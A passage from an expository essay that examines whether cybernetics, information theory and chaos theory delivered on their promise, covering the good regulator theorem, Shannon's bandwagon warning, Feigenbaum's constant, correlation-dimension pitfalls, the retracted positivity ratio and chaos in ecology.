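The simple form of the law assumes that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, and that the regulator detects each disturbance before responding, which is the best case for control. The first assumption often fails. A tortoise's shell, for instance, turns many different blows into the same harmless result without any response. Ashby therefore extended the law to cases where, under any one response, each outcome follows from k different disturbances. The minimum then falls to r/(kc). With k = 4 in the example above, the minimum would be 8/(4 × 2) = 1, and two responses could be enough for perfect control. This is why a heater that can only switch on and off copes with many kinds of weather, if people count every comfortable temperature as the same outcome.

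Ashby wrote that his law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table and not the properties of any machine, so no invention can break it. But to calculate a limit from it for a company or a government, someone has to list the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes that count as equal, and different lists give different limits. Without such lists, the law offers only the advice to keep many options open. Ashby noted that it closely matches Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message, but a communications engineer can measure the quantities in Shannon's theorem.

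### Does every good regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a bolder claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their set-up, each state s of a system has a known probability, a regulator makes a response r, and r and s together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so r = h(s) for some function h.

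The proof is short. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If it uses several responses to produce that outcome, it can drop all but one without loss.

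Conant and Ashby called the function h a model of the system. But h can discard nearly all information about the system, whereas most people expect a model to describe how the system works. The dial's regulator only has to distinguish positions above 3 from the rest. If one response is best in every state, then h is constant, and a regulator that always responds the same way counts as a model. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), adds that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. He writes that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen on any mathematics paper.

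Conant and Ashby knew about some of this. They wrote that a regulator can be equally good without being a model, but only if it is more complicated than necessary. They also remarked that one could make almost any assertion true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions. Yet they concluded that model-making had become compulsory and that their theorem founded a "theoretical neurology". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports more than 1,700 citations of their paper.

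Later versions of the 1970 good regulator theorem either add conditions or weaken what counts as a model. In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives some information and must decide what to remember before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If memory is limited and the tasks vary enough, the best thing to remember is equivalent to the probability of every state of the system given what the regulator has seen, which is a model in the ordinary sense. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) needs almost no conditions, but it proves only that an observer can interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, and those beliefs may be trivial. For neural networks, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds the 1970 theorem of little immediate use because its premises are very unlikely to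 hold in practice.

Control engineers have a similar theorem that does help them build things, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the mid-1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets it beside Conant and Ashby's result. The principle is that, under stated conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, if a car's cruise control only adds throttle in proportion to the error in speed, the car must stay a little slow on a long hill, because with no error there would be no extra throttle. A controller that also keeps a running total of past errors can hold the extra throttle when the error is zero. The running total then stays constant, as the slope does, so it is the "model" that the controller needs and the specific part that an engineer should add.

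### How the field came apart

*A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) describes how the original group split. The work of Alan Turing and von Neumann became part of computer science and artificial intelligence, and Wiener's became part of electrical engineering. Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy conferences, wanted to understand the brain, and his work led to "second-order cybernetics", which treats the observer as part of the system. Bateson and Mead worked on anthropology, psychology and family therapy. The engineers prospered and mostly stopped using the word "cybernetics". The American Society for Cybernetics kept the word, but it usually had fewer than 400 members, and only about 100 after it decided in 1987 to focus on second-order cybernetics.

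Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) gives several reasons for the decline of cybernetics, which Thomas Swann summarises in his review, *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*. Science fiction had given cybernetics a bad image, Wiener was an outsider, and talk of an "information society" drew attention away. Scientists also came to doubt that cybernetics was a quantitative science. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist within the movement, complained that its theorems had rarely "predicted a novel effect or explained a mysterious one".

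Politics affected cybernetics. Wiener publicly opposed military research, and the FBI monitored him. He fell out permanently with McCulloch, who had close links to the government. But the Cold War also helped the field. The Soviet government funded it generously because some officials hoped it would help them run a planned economy, and Americans began to worry about a "cybernetics gap". The CIA provided some of the money that revived the field in the United States.

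Funding cuts came too late to be the main cause of cybernetics' decline. Mead had already said in 1968 that "the whole thing fragmented", and it was not until the early 1970s that the Mansfield Amendment cut off government money for research without a military purpose. The lost funding included money for work at the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois, the leading American centre for cybernetics, and this could explain why the engineering survived and the rest did not.

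Cybernetics lost the subject of thinking machines to artificial intelligence. According to Wikiwand's *Dartmouth workshop*, "cybernetics" was one of several names for research on thinking machines when John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955. McCarthy later wrote that he wanted to avoid both the association with cybernetics and arguments with Wiener. After the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, Umpleby says, people who wanted to understand the brain had little to do with people who wanted to write useful programs. But this rivalry doesn't explain why cybernetics achieved so little in sociology, where symbolic AI was hardly a competitor.

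Umpleby puts more weight on universities. Established departments saw a field that crossed their boundaries as a threat, and most cybernetics programmes closed when their founders retired or died. However, computer science was also new and crossed boundaries, and universities were creating departments for it in the 1960s. It had machines to build, and employers wanted its graduates. Commercial demand does not prove scientific merit, but cybernetics offered much less to students who did not already have another profession.

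The most convincing explanation is that the mathematics required long runs of consistent data, which only some fields could supply. An engineer can measure the error in a gun's aim thousands of times under the same conditions. Wiener thought that social scientists did not have enough such data to use his theory of prediction. He objected to their use of the mathematics, but not to their use of the general ideas. Stephan, in *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, another review of Kline's book, describes how grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics were much favoured in the 1950s. Researchers therefore had good reason to use the term even if they lacked the data to apply the mathematics.

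### What Shannon asked for

Information theory went through the same craze. In 1955 the chairman of the American radio engineers' group on information theory asked whether its members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. The next year, in his editorial "The Bandwagon", Shannon blamed the excitement partly on the subject's novelty and partly on its links with fashionable fields such as cybernetics. He admitted that the popularity was pleasant, but warned that this "somewhat artificial prosperity" could easily collapse overnight.

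Shannon believed that many of information theory's concepts would prove useful in other fields, and he found some of the early results promising. But he asked people in those fields to learn the mathematics and its use in communication thoroughly before trying anything else, and to remember that its main results were "aimed in a very specific direction". He also warned that testing each new application by experiment would be slow and tedious.

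He was just as strict with his own colleagues. He wrote that information theory had "certainly been sold, if not oversold" and that they should now do research instead of explaining the subject to others. He asked authors to submit only their best work, and only after they and their colleagues had criticised it carefully. He preferred a few first-rate papers to many half-finished ones, which he said wasted readers' time and did their writers no credit.

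Information theory could outlast its craze because it had answered a question that engineers already had. Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which suitable codes can make errors as rare as one likes and above which no code can. For example, a channel that flips 11% of binary digits at random has a capacity of 1 − H(0.11) ≈ 0.5 bits per digit, so reliable messages need about two transmitted digits for each digit of content. Capacity gave engineers a target, and in 1993 they announced practical codes, called turbo codes, that came close to it. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, wrote that the theory had cast about as much light on the communication engineer's problem as anyone could. But he also judged that most papers published on information theory up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work.

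### Information theory in psychology

Psychologists took up information theory quickly. Miller, in *Information Measurement*, joked that a few of them were making "considerable fuss" about it and dropping words like "noise" and "channel capacity" into surprising contexts. But some of them also did careful experiments. In 1952 William Hick measured how fast people could press the right key when one of several lamps came on. The time grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of lamps. The Hick–Hyman law says that

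reaction time = a + b × H,

where H is the entropy of the choice in bits and a and b are constants that the experimenter fits to the data. If b is 0.15 seconds, going from two lamps to four adds 0.15 seconds, and going from four to eight adds the same again. Ray Hyman showed in 1953 that reaction times also follow H when some lamps are more likely than others. This was a real test of the theory, since a simple count of the lamps would not predict it.

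The next step was to treat a person as a channel and measure the capacity. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a tone and had to say which one of a set it was. As the number of tones grew, the information people transmitted levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling about six tones apart without error. Information theory also helped researchers understand short-term memory by giving a clear prediction that proved false, that memory has a fixed capacity in bits. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, but they could also repeat about five words from a list of a thousand, which carry about 50. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, and psychologists kept that idea.

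Reaction times also turned out to be less simple. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people rest their fingers on keys and press whichever one vibrated. Their reaction times hardly rose as the number of keys went from two to eight, because pressing a key that vibrates under one's finger is so natural. The constant b therefore depends on how well the signals match the responses, and information theory cannot predict this.

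Luce (2003), in *Whatever happened to information theory in psychology?*, argued that Shannon's theory suits psychology poorly because it assumes messages are interchangeable labels with no structure, while the things people see and hear do have structure. Suppose one listener confuses each of ten tones only with its neighbours, while another, just as often, confuses each tone with one far away. Both transmit the same number of bits, but a psychologist would want to know why their mistakes differ so much. Nelson, in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, also cites Luce on the difficulty of measuring how uncertain a person feels and of connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Pierce was harsher in a 1961 book, describing much of this work as "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (reprinted by Mind Hacks in *Information theory and psychology*,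 2016).

Even so, psychologists and neuroscientists still use information measures. Psychology textbooks still teach students to calculate how many bits of information a person's answers carry about the stimulus. Neuroscientists often ask a question much closer to Shannon's own. A nerve cell sends a train of brief electrical pulses, and they want to know how much any receiver could learn from the pulses about what the animal sees. In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (1998), Strong and colleagues measured this for a motion-sensitive cell in a fly. It carried up to 90 bits per second, within a factor of two of the maximum its pulses could carry. This does not show that the fly's brain uses all of that information, and with too few recordings, chance patterns can look like information. But the number has a clear meaning, and the researchers did not have to guess in advance which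 features of the pulses matter.

### Was cybernetics absorbed?

Defenders of cybernetics argue that other fields absorbed it, so it did not fail. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, describes today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's work. Umpleby complains that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, rarely refer to cybernetics, and he thinks people keep reinventing its ideas because so few universities teach them. Stephan adds that research funded as part of a fad can still do some good.

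Much of this is true. The loss of a name is weak evidence that a field failed, as the ecologists who avoided the words "catastrophe theory" also show. Cybernetics brought engineers into contact with physiologists, and the comparison between an unstable machine and a shaking hand gave neuroscientists something to test.

Cybernetics took much of its mathematics of feedback from engineers who already had a use for it. Harold Black invented the negative feedback amplifier at Bell Labs in 1927, and five years later Harry Nyquist published a test for whether such a circuit would oscillate out of control. Both came well before Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). Claude Shannon, too, developed information theory for communication systems. Cybernetics added the claim that one science could cover machines, animals and societies, but other fields did not absorb that claim. Sociologists still talk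 about feedback, as control engineers do, but they can seldom write down the equation that would show whether a correction is too strong.

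## Which uses of chaos theory held up, and which did not?

Chaos theory is the study of systems that follow fixed rules but soon become unpredictable, because small differences in their starting state grow quickly. Its main ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s, and James Gleick's bestseller *Chaos* (1987) made it famous. Physicists used it to predict a number that they then measured in heated fluids and electrical circuits. Other researchers reported finding simple chaos in the climate, stock prices and brain waves, but most of those claims had failed by the mid-1990s. Ecologists gave up on chaos at about the same time, though some now think they did so too soon.

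### A simple rule that produces chaos

The usual first example is the logistic map, a model of a population that breeds once a year. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, then

next x = a × x × (1 − x),

where a measures how fast the population breeds and (1 − x) represents the effect of crowding. The rule is deterministic, which means that it contains no randomness and the first value of x fixes all the later ones.

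An attractor is the set of values that a system settles into. When a is 2.5, the population settles at 0.6 from almost any start, so the attractor is a single point. When a is 3.2, the population ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and the attractor has two points. When a is 4, a typical population never settles or repeats itself, and it wanders over the whole range from 0 to 1. Here are two populations with a = 4 that start almost the same:

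| Year | First population | Second population | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such gaps grow. Each year the rule multiplies a tiny gap by the slope of its graph at the current x, whose size is |a(1 − 2x)|. The exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of that number:

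λ = average of ln |a(1 − 2x)|.

For a = 4 the average is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a tiny gap doubles each year on average. Eight doublings turn 0.001 into 0.256, close to the gap in the last row. For a = 2.5 the exponent is −0.69, and gaps halve each year. A system is chaotic if its values stay within bounds, never settle into a repeating cycle and have a positive Lyapunov exponent. *Chaos in Ecology* (Hastings, Hom and colleagues, 1993) uses the sensitivity to the starting state that a positive exponent measures as its working definition of chaos.

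Better measurement extends the forecast surprisingly little. With a = 4, measuring the starting population a million times more precisely adds only about 20 years, because 20 doublings multiply the error by about a million.

### Feigenbaum's constant

As a rises, the logistic map reaches chaos by period doubling. The attractor goes from one point to two at a = 3, to four at 3.4495, to eight at 3.5441 and to sixteen at 3.5644. The first doubling occurs because the rule multiplies a small deviation from the steady population by 2 − a each year. For a = 2.5 that factor is −0.5, so the population overshoots by less each time. Once a passes 3, the factor is below −1 and the population overshoots by more each time. The bend in the graph stops the swings from growing for ever, and the population settles into alternating between a high and a low value.

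The distances between these doublings are 0.4495, 0.0946 and 0.0203. Dividing each by the next gives 4.75 and then 4.66. In the 1970s the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found that this ratio approaches 4.6692016…, and that very different rules lead to the same number. For example, replacing x(1 − x) with sin(πx) does not change it. In the logistic map, infinitely many doublings occur by a = 3.57, where chaos begins.

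Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, explains where the constant comes from. Suppose one applies the rule twice in a row, looks only at the part of the graph around the top of the original hump, turns it upside down and magnifies it. The result looks much like the original graph. Each further doubling repeats this on a smaller piece, so in the end only the shape of the very top matters. The magnified graphs approach a single curve g, which satisfies

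g(x) = −α g(g(−x/α)),

where α is the magnification. A rough solution takes only a few lines. If g(x) = 1 + bx², then matching the constant terms gives α(1 + b) = −1, and matching the x² terms gives α = −2b. Together these give α = 1 + √3, or about 2.73. With one more approximation, Rothman shows that the ratio between doublings is about α² − α, or 4.73. Keeping more terms brings the two numbers to 2.503 and 4.669.

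This calculation assumes only that the original rule's graph has one smooth hump with a top like a parabola, though the full theorem adds a technical condition. A hump with a flatter top, like that of −x⁴, gives a different constant, about 7.28. By 1981 mathematicians had largely proved the result under certain assumptions, as Physics Today reported at the time.

In *Universal Behavior in Nonlinear Systems*, Feigenbaum wrote that his constant, the limiting ratio of the distances between successive period doublings, "must appear as a natural rate in oscillators, populations, fluids" and anything else that becomes turbulent through period doubling. Experimenters can test this without knowing the system's equations. They can vary any smooth control, because relabelling its scale changes the distances between doublings but not the ratio they approach. The brightness exponents that catastrophe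 theory gives for light have the same advantage.

Albert Libchaber and Jean Maurer found period doubling in liquid helium heated from below. According to Georgia Tech's *A very brief history of universality in period doubling*, the theory would have remained a curiosity to most scientists without their experiment and the many that followed. Libchaber, Laroche and Fauve then tested it more precisely in *Period doubling cascade in mercury, a quantitative measurement* (1982). They heated mercury in a cell 28 millimetres long, where it formed four rolling currents, and recorded the temperature with a small sensor in the bottom plate. As they increased the heating, the temperature began to oscillate, and the period of the oscillation doubled again and again. They could measure the start of each doubling until the period was sixteen times the original.

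The last three doublings gave a ratio of 4.4, about 6% below the theoretical value. The theory predicts that the ratio approaches this value only after many doublings, so a perfect match would have been surprising. The experimenters also measured how much weaker each new oscillation was than the one before and found a factor of about 5. This was a weaker test, because theorists had calculated values ranging from 4.58 to 6.5.

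The experimenters applied a magnetic field to damp the mercury's oscillations because they knew this would favour period doubling, and they expected other routes to chaos at other field strengths. Feigenbaum's theory therefore predicts how a series of doublings will unfold but not which fluids will have one. *Period Doubling and Chaotic Behavior in a Driven Anharmonic Oscillator* (Linsay, 1981) confirmed the same ratio in an electrical oscillator, which is physically very different from heated mercury but also undergoes period doubling. Without Feigenbaum's mathematics, nobody would have had a reason to expect a ratio of 4.669 in either system.

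### Weather forecasting

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist, discovered in 1961 that weather models are sensitive to small changes in their starting values, when he restarted a computer simulation from numbers he had rounded to three decimal places. The new run stayed close to the old one for a while and then diverged. Lorenz later estimated that even a very good model could not forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead.

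Forecasters now use this sensitivity to small errors to judge how reliable a forecast is. A traditional forecast runs a model once from the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state. In December 1992 the main European and American forecasting centres also began running their models many times each day from slightly different starting states, all of which fit the observations about equally well. If the runs stay close together, forecasters can trust the result. If 35 of 50 runs produce rain on Thursday, they can give a 70% chance of rain, and later check whether it rained on about 70% of such days. The European centre also calculates which small changes to the starting state its model will amplify most over the first two days, and includes those changes in its set of starting states. The growth rate of these changes is a short-term counterpart of the Lyapunov exponent.

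Even without chaos theory, a statistician could have proposed running a model many times, since every measurement has some error. But chaos theory explained why measurement errors matter so much, and why forecasters should expect the size of the resulting forecast errors to depend on the day's weather. The method also doesn't assume that the atmosphere is simple, since forecasters use models with many millions of variables, which they build from the known physics of air and water.

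### Looking for attractors in data

Economists and neuroscientists had no such equations. They had records of a single quantity, such as a share index or the voltage on a patch of scalp, and wanted to know whether its irregular behaviour came from chance or from a simple chaotic system. Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published a method in 1983 that seemed to answer this question, and people soon applied it widely.

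The method starts by turning the record into points in space. For a list of daily temperatures, the first point's coordinates might be the temperatures on days 1, 2 and 3, the second point's those on days 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The mathematician Floris Takens had proved that this procedure can rebuild an attractor from a single measured quantity. Flagg, Lewis and colleagues (2025) state in *Distinguishing Stochastic Fluctuations from Deterministic Population Dynamics* that the theorem requires the number of coordinates to be more than twice the attractor's dimension.

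The researcher then counts the pairs of points that lie within a distance r of each other. If the points lie along a line, halving r leaves about half as many pairs. On a surface it leaves a quarter, and in a solid an eighth. In general,

share of pairs closer than r ∝ r^D,

where D is the correlation dimension. It doesn't have to be a whole number, since many chaotic attractors are fractals. On a graph of the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of r, D is the slope.

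Finally, the researcher repeats the count with four coordinates, then five, and so on. If the points come from an attractor, the slope levels off at the attractor's dimension, but if they come from pure, uncorrelated noise, it keeps rising because the points spread into every available dimension. A low dimension excited researchers because it meant that a handful of equations might govern the whole system.

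In 1984 Catherine Nicolis and Grégoire Nicolis applied the method to the climate of the past million years. They used oxygen isotopes in a deep-sea sediment core, which reflect how much ice covered the land. They found a dimension of about 3.1, which suggested that as few as four variables could account for the ice ages.

Grassberger himself rejected the result in 1986 after finding no sign of a low-dimensional attractor. The earlier analysis had used 500 values interpolated from fewer than 200 measurements. Interpolated values lie on a smooth curve, so each point is close to those just before and after it in time. These close pairs lower the slope even though they are not evidence of an attractor.

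How long does a record have to be? Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle gave a simple limit in 1992. A record of N points has about N²/2 pairs. To measure a slope at all, one needs to vary r by at least a factor of ten, and if the dimension is D, this reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 10^D. At least one pair must be left, so D can be at most about

2 log₁₀ N.

A thousand points can therefore never give a dimension above about 6, whatever the system. An estimate of 6 from a thousand points may reflect only the length of the record. This limit alone does not rule out the climate result, since even 184 points allow a dimension of up to 4.5. But a record can satisfy the limit and still be too short. Leonard Smith had argued in 1988 that an attractor of dimension D requires 42^D points, or about 74,000 for a three-dimensional attractor, though others found this too strict.

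Al Osborne and Antonello Provenzale found a deeper problem in 1989, which longer records do not solve. They studied coloured noise, a random signal in which slow variations are stronger than fast ones. If its power at frequency f is proportional to f^(−s), with s between 1 and 3, its correlation dimension levels off at

D = 2/(s − 1).

For s = 5/3, a common value for gusts of wind, the dimension is exactly 3. Coloured noise drifts slowly, so its path through space is a crinkled curve that never fills the available dimensions. A purely random signal can therefore have a finite dimension, which researchers had taken as the mark of a simple deterministic system.

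James Theiler and colleagues turned this objection into a practical test in 1992. They proposed comparing the real record with artificial ones, called surrogates, that share its slow and fast variations but are otherwise random. To make a surrogate, a researcher splits the real record into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave sideways by a random amount without changing its strength, and adds the waves up again. The researcher then calculates the correlation dimension, or any other measure, for the real record and the surrogates. If the real record were also just coloured noise, it would have a lower dimension than all of 19 surrogates only one time in twenty. Interpretability researchers now make similar comparisons with random networks.

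A record that differs from its surrogates may be chaotic, but it may also come from another kind of random process or from a system that changed partway through. In 1989, for example, José Scheinkman and Blake LeBaron found structure in weekly stock returns that disappeared when they shuffled the weeks. David Hsieh showed in 1991 that most such structure comes from changes in volatility. Turbulent weeks tend to follow turbulent weeks, a pattern that economists can describe with a random model and that does not help anyone predict whether prices will rise or fall.

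Claims about the brain held up less well. In the 1980s several groups reported low-dimensional attractors in recordings of brain waves. Theiler and Paul Rapp reanalyzed some of Rapp's recordings in 1996 and concluded that the low dimensions came from sampling the signal so often that successive values were nearly the same. They found some evidence of nonlinear structure but none of low-dimensional chaos. Recordings of epileptic seizures differ more clearly from surrogate data, so the test did not overturn all of the earlier findings.

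### The critical positivity ratio

Climate researchers had at least applied chaos theory to measurements. In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada used it to derive their claim that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish otherwise. They said the same thresholds held for individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013 other scholars had cited their article 322 times, and Fredrickson had written a popular book about the "3-to-1 ratio".

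The thresholds came from three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature, σ and b are properties of the fluid and its flow, and r measures how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. Losada had observed 60 business teams of eight people in meetings. He recorded whether their remarks were positive or negative, whether they concerned themselves or others, and whether they asked questions or argued for a view. He used the Lorenz equations to describe how these three features of the remarks change during a meeting. For r, he used the number of strong links between the behaviour of different team members, which averaged 32 in the best teams, 22 in middling ones and 18 in the worst.

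Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, reconstructed the derivation. Nicholas Brown was a student of positive psychology, Alan Sokal a physicist and Harris Friedman a psychologist. An earlier article by Losada and Emily Heaphy had connected r to the emotional ratio with the formula

positive/negative = (r − 17)/b.

With the usual illustrative values σ = 10 and b = 8/3, the steady flow in Lorenz's model becomes unstable at r = 24.7368. Putting this into the formula gives 2.9013.

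Nothing about emotions determines those values. Lorenz took σ = 10 from an earlier paper, which had used it because it was a convenient number. Brown and colleagues point out that σ = 16 would have put the threshold for happiness at 4.1655. The number 17 is one more than the value at which Losada started his simulations, and that starting value has no effect on where the Lorenz attractor lies. The formula gave ratios of 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 for the three groups of teams, very close to the observed averages of 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363. But Brown and colleagues concluded that Losada and Heaphy had chosen the shift and scale after the fact to make the numbers agree.

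They also list what anyone must show before using differential equations in this way. The variables must be precisely defined, change smoothly, and evolve without much outside influence or chance. Their rate of change must depend only on their present values, which here would mean that the people in the meetings had no memory. The researcher must also justify the particular equations. Losada did none of this, and the articles contain no measured curves of X, Y and Z to compare with the model.

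The upper threshold rests on a mathematical mistake. Fredrickson and Losada equated flourishing with chaos and thought that chaos in the Lorenz equations ends at about r = 48, but there is only a very narrow window of regular behaviour there, and chaos returns above it.

Raimo Hämäläinen and colleagues, who had drawn little attention when they questioned the model in 2008, replied that its main faults were in its justification and interpretation, not its mathematics. Brown and colleagues largely agreed. Fredrickson accepted that the modelling was questionable but defended the separate evidence that a higher ratio is good for people. The journal withdrew the model and both thresholds. The flourishing students Fredrickson studied did have a higher average ratio than the others, 3.2 against 2.3, and Brown and colleagues had never denied that positive emotions help. But in *The Persistence of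 Wishful Thinking* (2014), they maintained that there was still no evidence for a tipping point at any value.

### Chaos returns to ecology

Ecologists had a better reason to expect chaos. In the 1970s Robert May showed that simple population models such as the logistic map can fluctuate wildly without any influence from the weather. But when ecologists fitted such models to real populations, very few of the fitted models were chaotic, and the largest survey, in 2007, found chaos in only one of 634 records. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), theories of chaos in ecosystems had gone out of fashion by the mid-1990s.

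Experimenters have found chaos in laboratory populations. In 1997 Robert Costantino and colleagues used a model of flour beetles, with separate equations for larvae, pupae and adults, to predict how the insects' numbers would change at different rates of adult recruitment. They then set those rates by hand, and the populations shifted from regular to chaotic behaviour much as the model predicted. More recently, *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* described chaos between two types of the bacterium *E. coli*, whose food supply the experimenters renewed at intervals. These experiments show that living populations can be chaotic, but they don't show how often wild populations are.

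Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, suspected that the earlier surveys had used the wrong methods. A one-dimensional model such as the logistic map predicts next year's population from this year's alone, so it treats the effects of predators, competitors and food as random noise. Rogers and colleagues instead used methods that draw on several past values and assume no particular equation.

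They first tested six methods of detecting chaos on simulated populations. They used 37 models to generate chaotic, regular and random populations, with realistic noise and short records. Three methods failed badly. One popular way of estimating the Lyapunov exponent, for example, classified 66% of the non-chaotic series as chaotic. The best method fits many local linear models to the data and calculates the exponent from their slopes. It wrongly reported chaos in 4% of non-chaotic series and missed it in 29% of chaotic ones.

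They then applied the three surviving methods to 172 records of wild populations, each with between 30 and 197 observations. The best method classified 34% as chaotic, and the other two classified 41% and 51%. The share was 81% for plant plankton, 77% for animal plankton, 43% for insects, 29% for bony fish, 18% for birds and 16% for mammals. When they restricted the best method to one dimension, it classified only about 10% as chaotic, and when they used the equations from earlier surveys, the total was 6% or less. So the choice of model explains much of the difference from the older results. Aaron King, an ecologist, told Quanta Magazine that the team had looked for chaos "in a more sensible way".

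The length of a record also mattered. Among records with at least 70 observations, 58% were chaotic. When Rogers and colleagues shortened the chaotic records to 30 observations, 42% no longer counted as chaotic. Short records therefore seem to hide chaos more often than they falsely suggest it, the opposite of what happened with the correlation dimension.

The 34% is less reliable as an estimate for nature as a whole. Almost all the plankton records came from one place, so they may be repeated counts of a single chaotic system. When Rogers and colleagues counted locations instead, and called a location chaotic only if most of its records were, they found chaos in 12 out of 57, or 21%. They also analysed 34 further records of animal plankton from three lakes and found chaos in 47%. Birds and mammals made up 58% of the original records but are less than 1% of the world's species, which suggests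 that the true share could be higher.

Noise remains the main worry. Flagg and colleagues simulated populations that were not chaotic and found that enough noise could make their Lyapunov exponents positive. In a beetle model that was chaotic, noise hid the chaos. The team calls these results preliminary. Rogers and colleagues had already included noise in their simulations. If their method mistook noise for chaos, one would expect the records it called chaotic to be the least predictable, but they were slightly more predictable than the others. Still, a 4% error rate in simulations applies to nature only if the simulated noise resembles natural noise.

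Lindström (2026), in *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, asks the more basic question of whether population counts can reveal nonlinear behaviour at all, since chaos is impossible without it. Lindström modelled microbes in a closed laboratory vessel, where growth is nonlinear by construction and the only noise comes from the limited number of individuals. Standard statistical criteria could detect the nonlinearity only if the population sometimes fell very low, and even the longest classic records, with a few hundred counts, were barely long enough. This is a serious warning, but the modelled population stays near a steady level, where almost any curve looks straight. A chaotic population would usually range more widely, making nonlinearity easier to detect.

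If Rogers and colleagues are right, short-term forecasts of many populations are possible but precise long-term ones are not. That would matter to fishery managers, who often set catches as if a stock had a steady natural level to return to. Rogers and colleagues advise against targets based on such a level, but they did not test whether fisheries would do better without them.

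## Why do research fields adopt frameworks that do not pay off?

Catastrophe theory, cybernetics and chaos theory all attracted researchers faster than anyone could test their applications. Sociologists have tried to explain this by studying how scientists choose projects, and other researchers have studied how readers react to equations.

### Does science have fashions?

In a 1969 article, the sociologist Diana Crane asked whether fashion exists in science. It is hard to tell, because a rush into a new subject looks much the same whether researchers are following results or each other.

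*La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) examined all the publications from 25 years of work on one problem in sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5% of the authors had published on the problem. Those early authors produced roughly nine times as many innovations per person as the people who came later. This is consistent with latecomers joining because the subject was popular, but easy discoveries tend to come first in any subject, and two thirds of the innovations were still to come.

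Barber, in *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*, complained that people use the word "fashion" loosely and overemphasize its negative side. Barber traced fashions in social science to new ideas, methods and forms of access, to new recruits, funds and professorships, and to the social problems of the day. A field can gain money and jobs whether or not its ideas work. Irwin Sperber's 1990 book went further, claiming that fashion influences science as profoundly as it does clothes and cars, though a reviewer, in *Fashions in Science* (1992), thought Sperber had an agenda.

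### A bandwagon that paid off

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura (1988) used interviews and laboratory observation to study such a rush while it was happening. Fujimura defines a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem, a definition that does not depend on whether the approach is good.

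The approach in this case combined a theory of cancer with recombinant DNA methods. The theory was that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The methods let biologists copy genes and move them between species, and by the early 1980s they were standard enough for non-specialists to use. Laboratories could use the theory and methods together to decide which gene to alter, how to alter it and how to interpret the outcome.

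Fujimura calls a problem "doable" if a laboratory can solve it with the money, skills and time it has. She thinks the package spread because it supplied so many doable problems. For example, one senior scientist had spent years studying how radiation makes cells cancerous. He sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the new techniques, and his group could then stay with its old subject and ask whether radiation alters these genes.

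Career pressures also drew scientists to oncogene research. A virologist told Fujimura that funders would not support anyone who expected no progress within five years. Another scientist said that new professors who needed data quickly to win a first grant would add a small piece to an already popular subject. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since the category was new in 1983. But spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Fujimura concluded that by 1984 people were joining mainly because others had joined. That year, *Science* still called the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers circumstantial.

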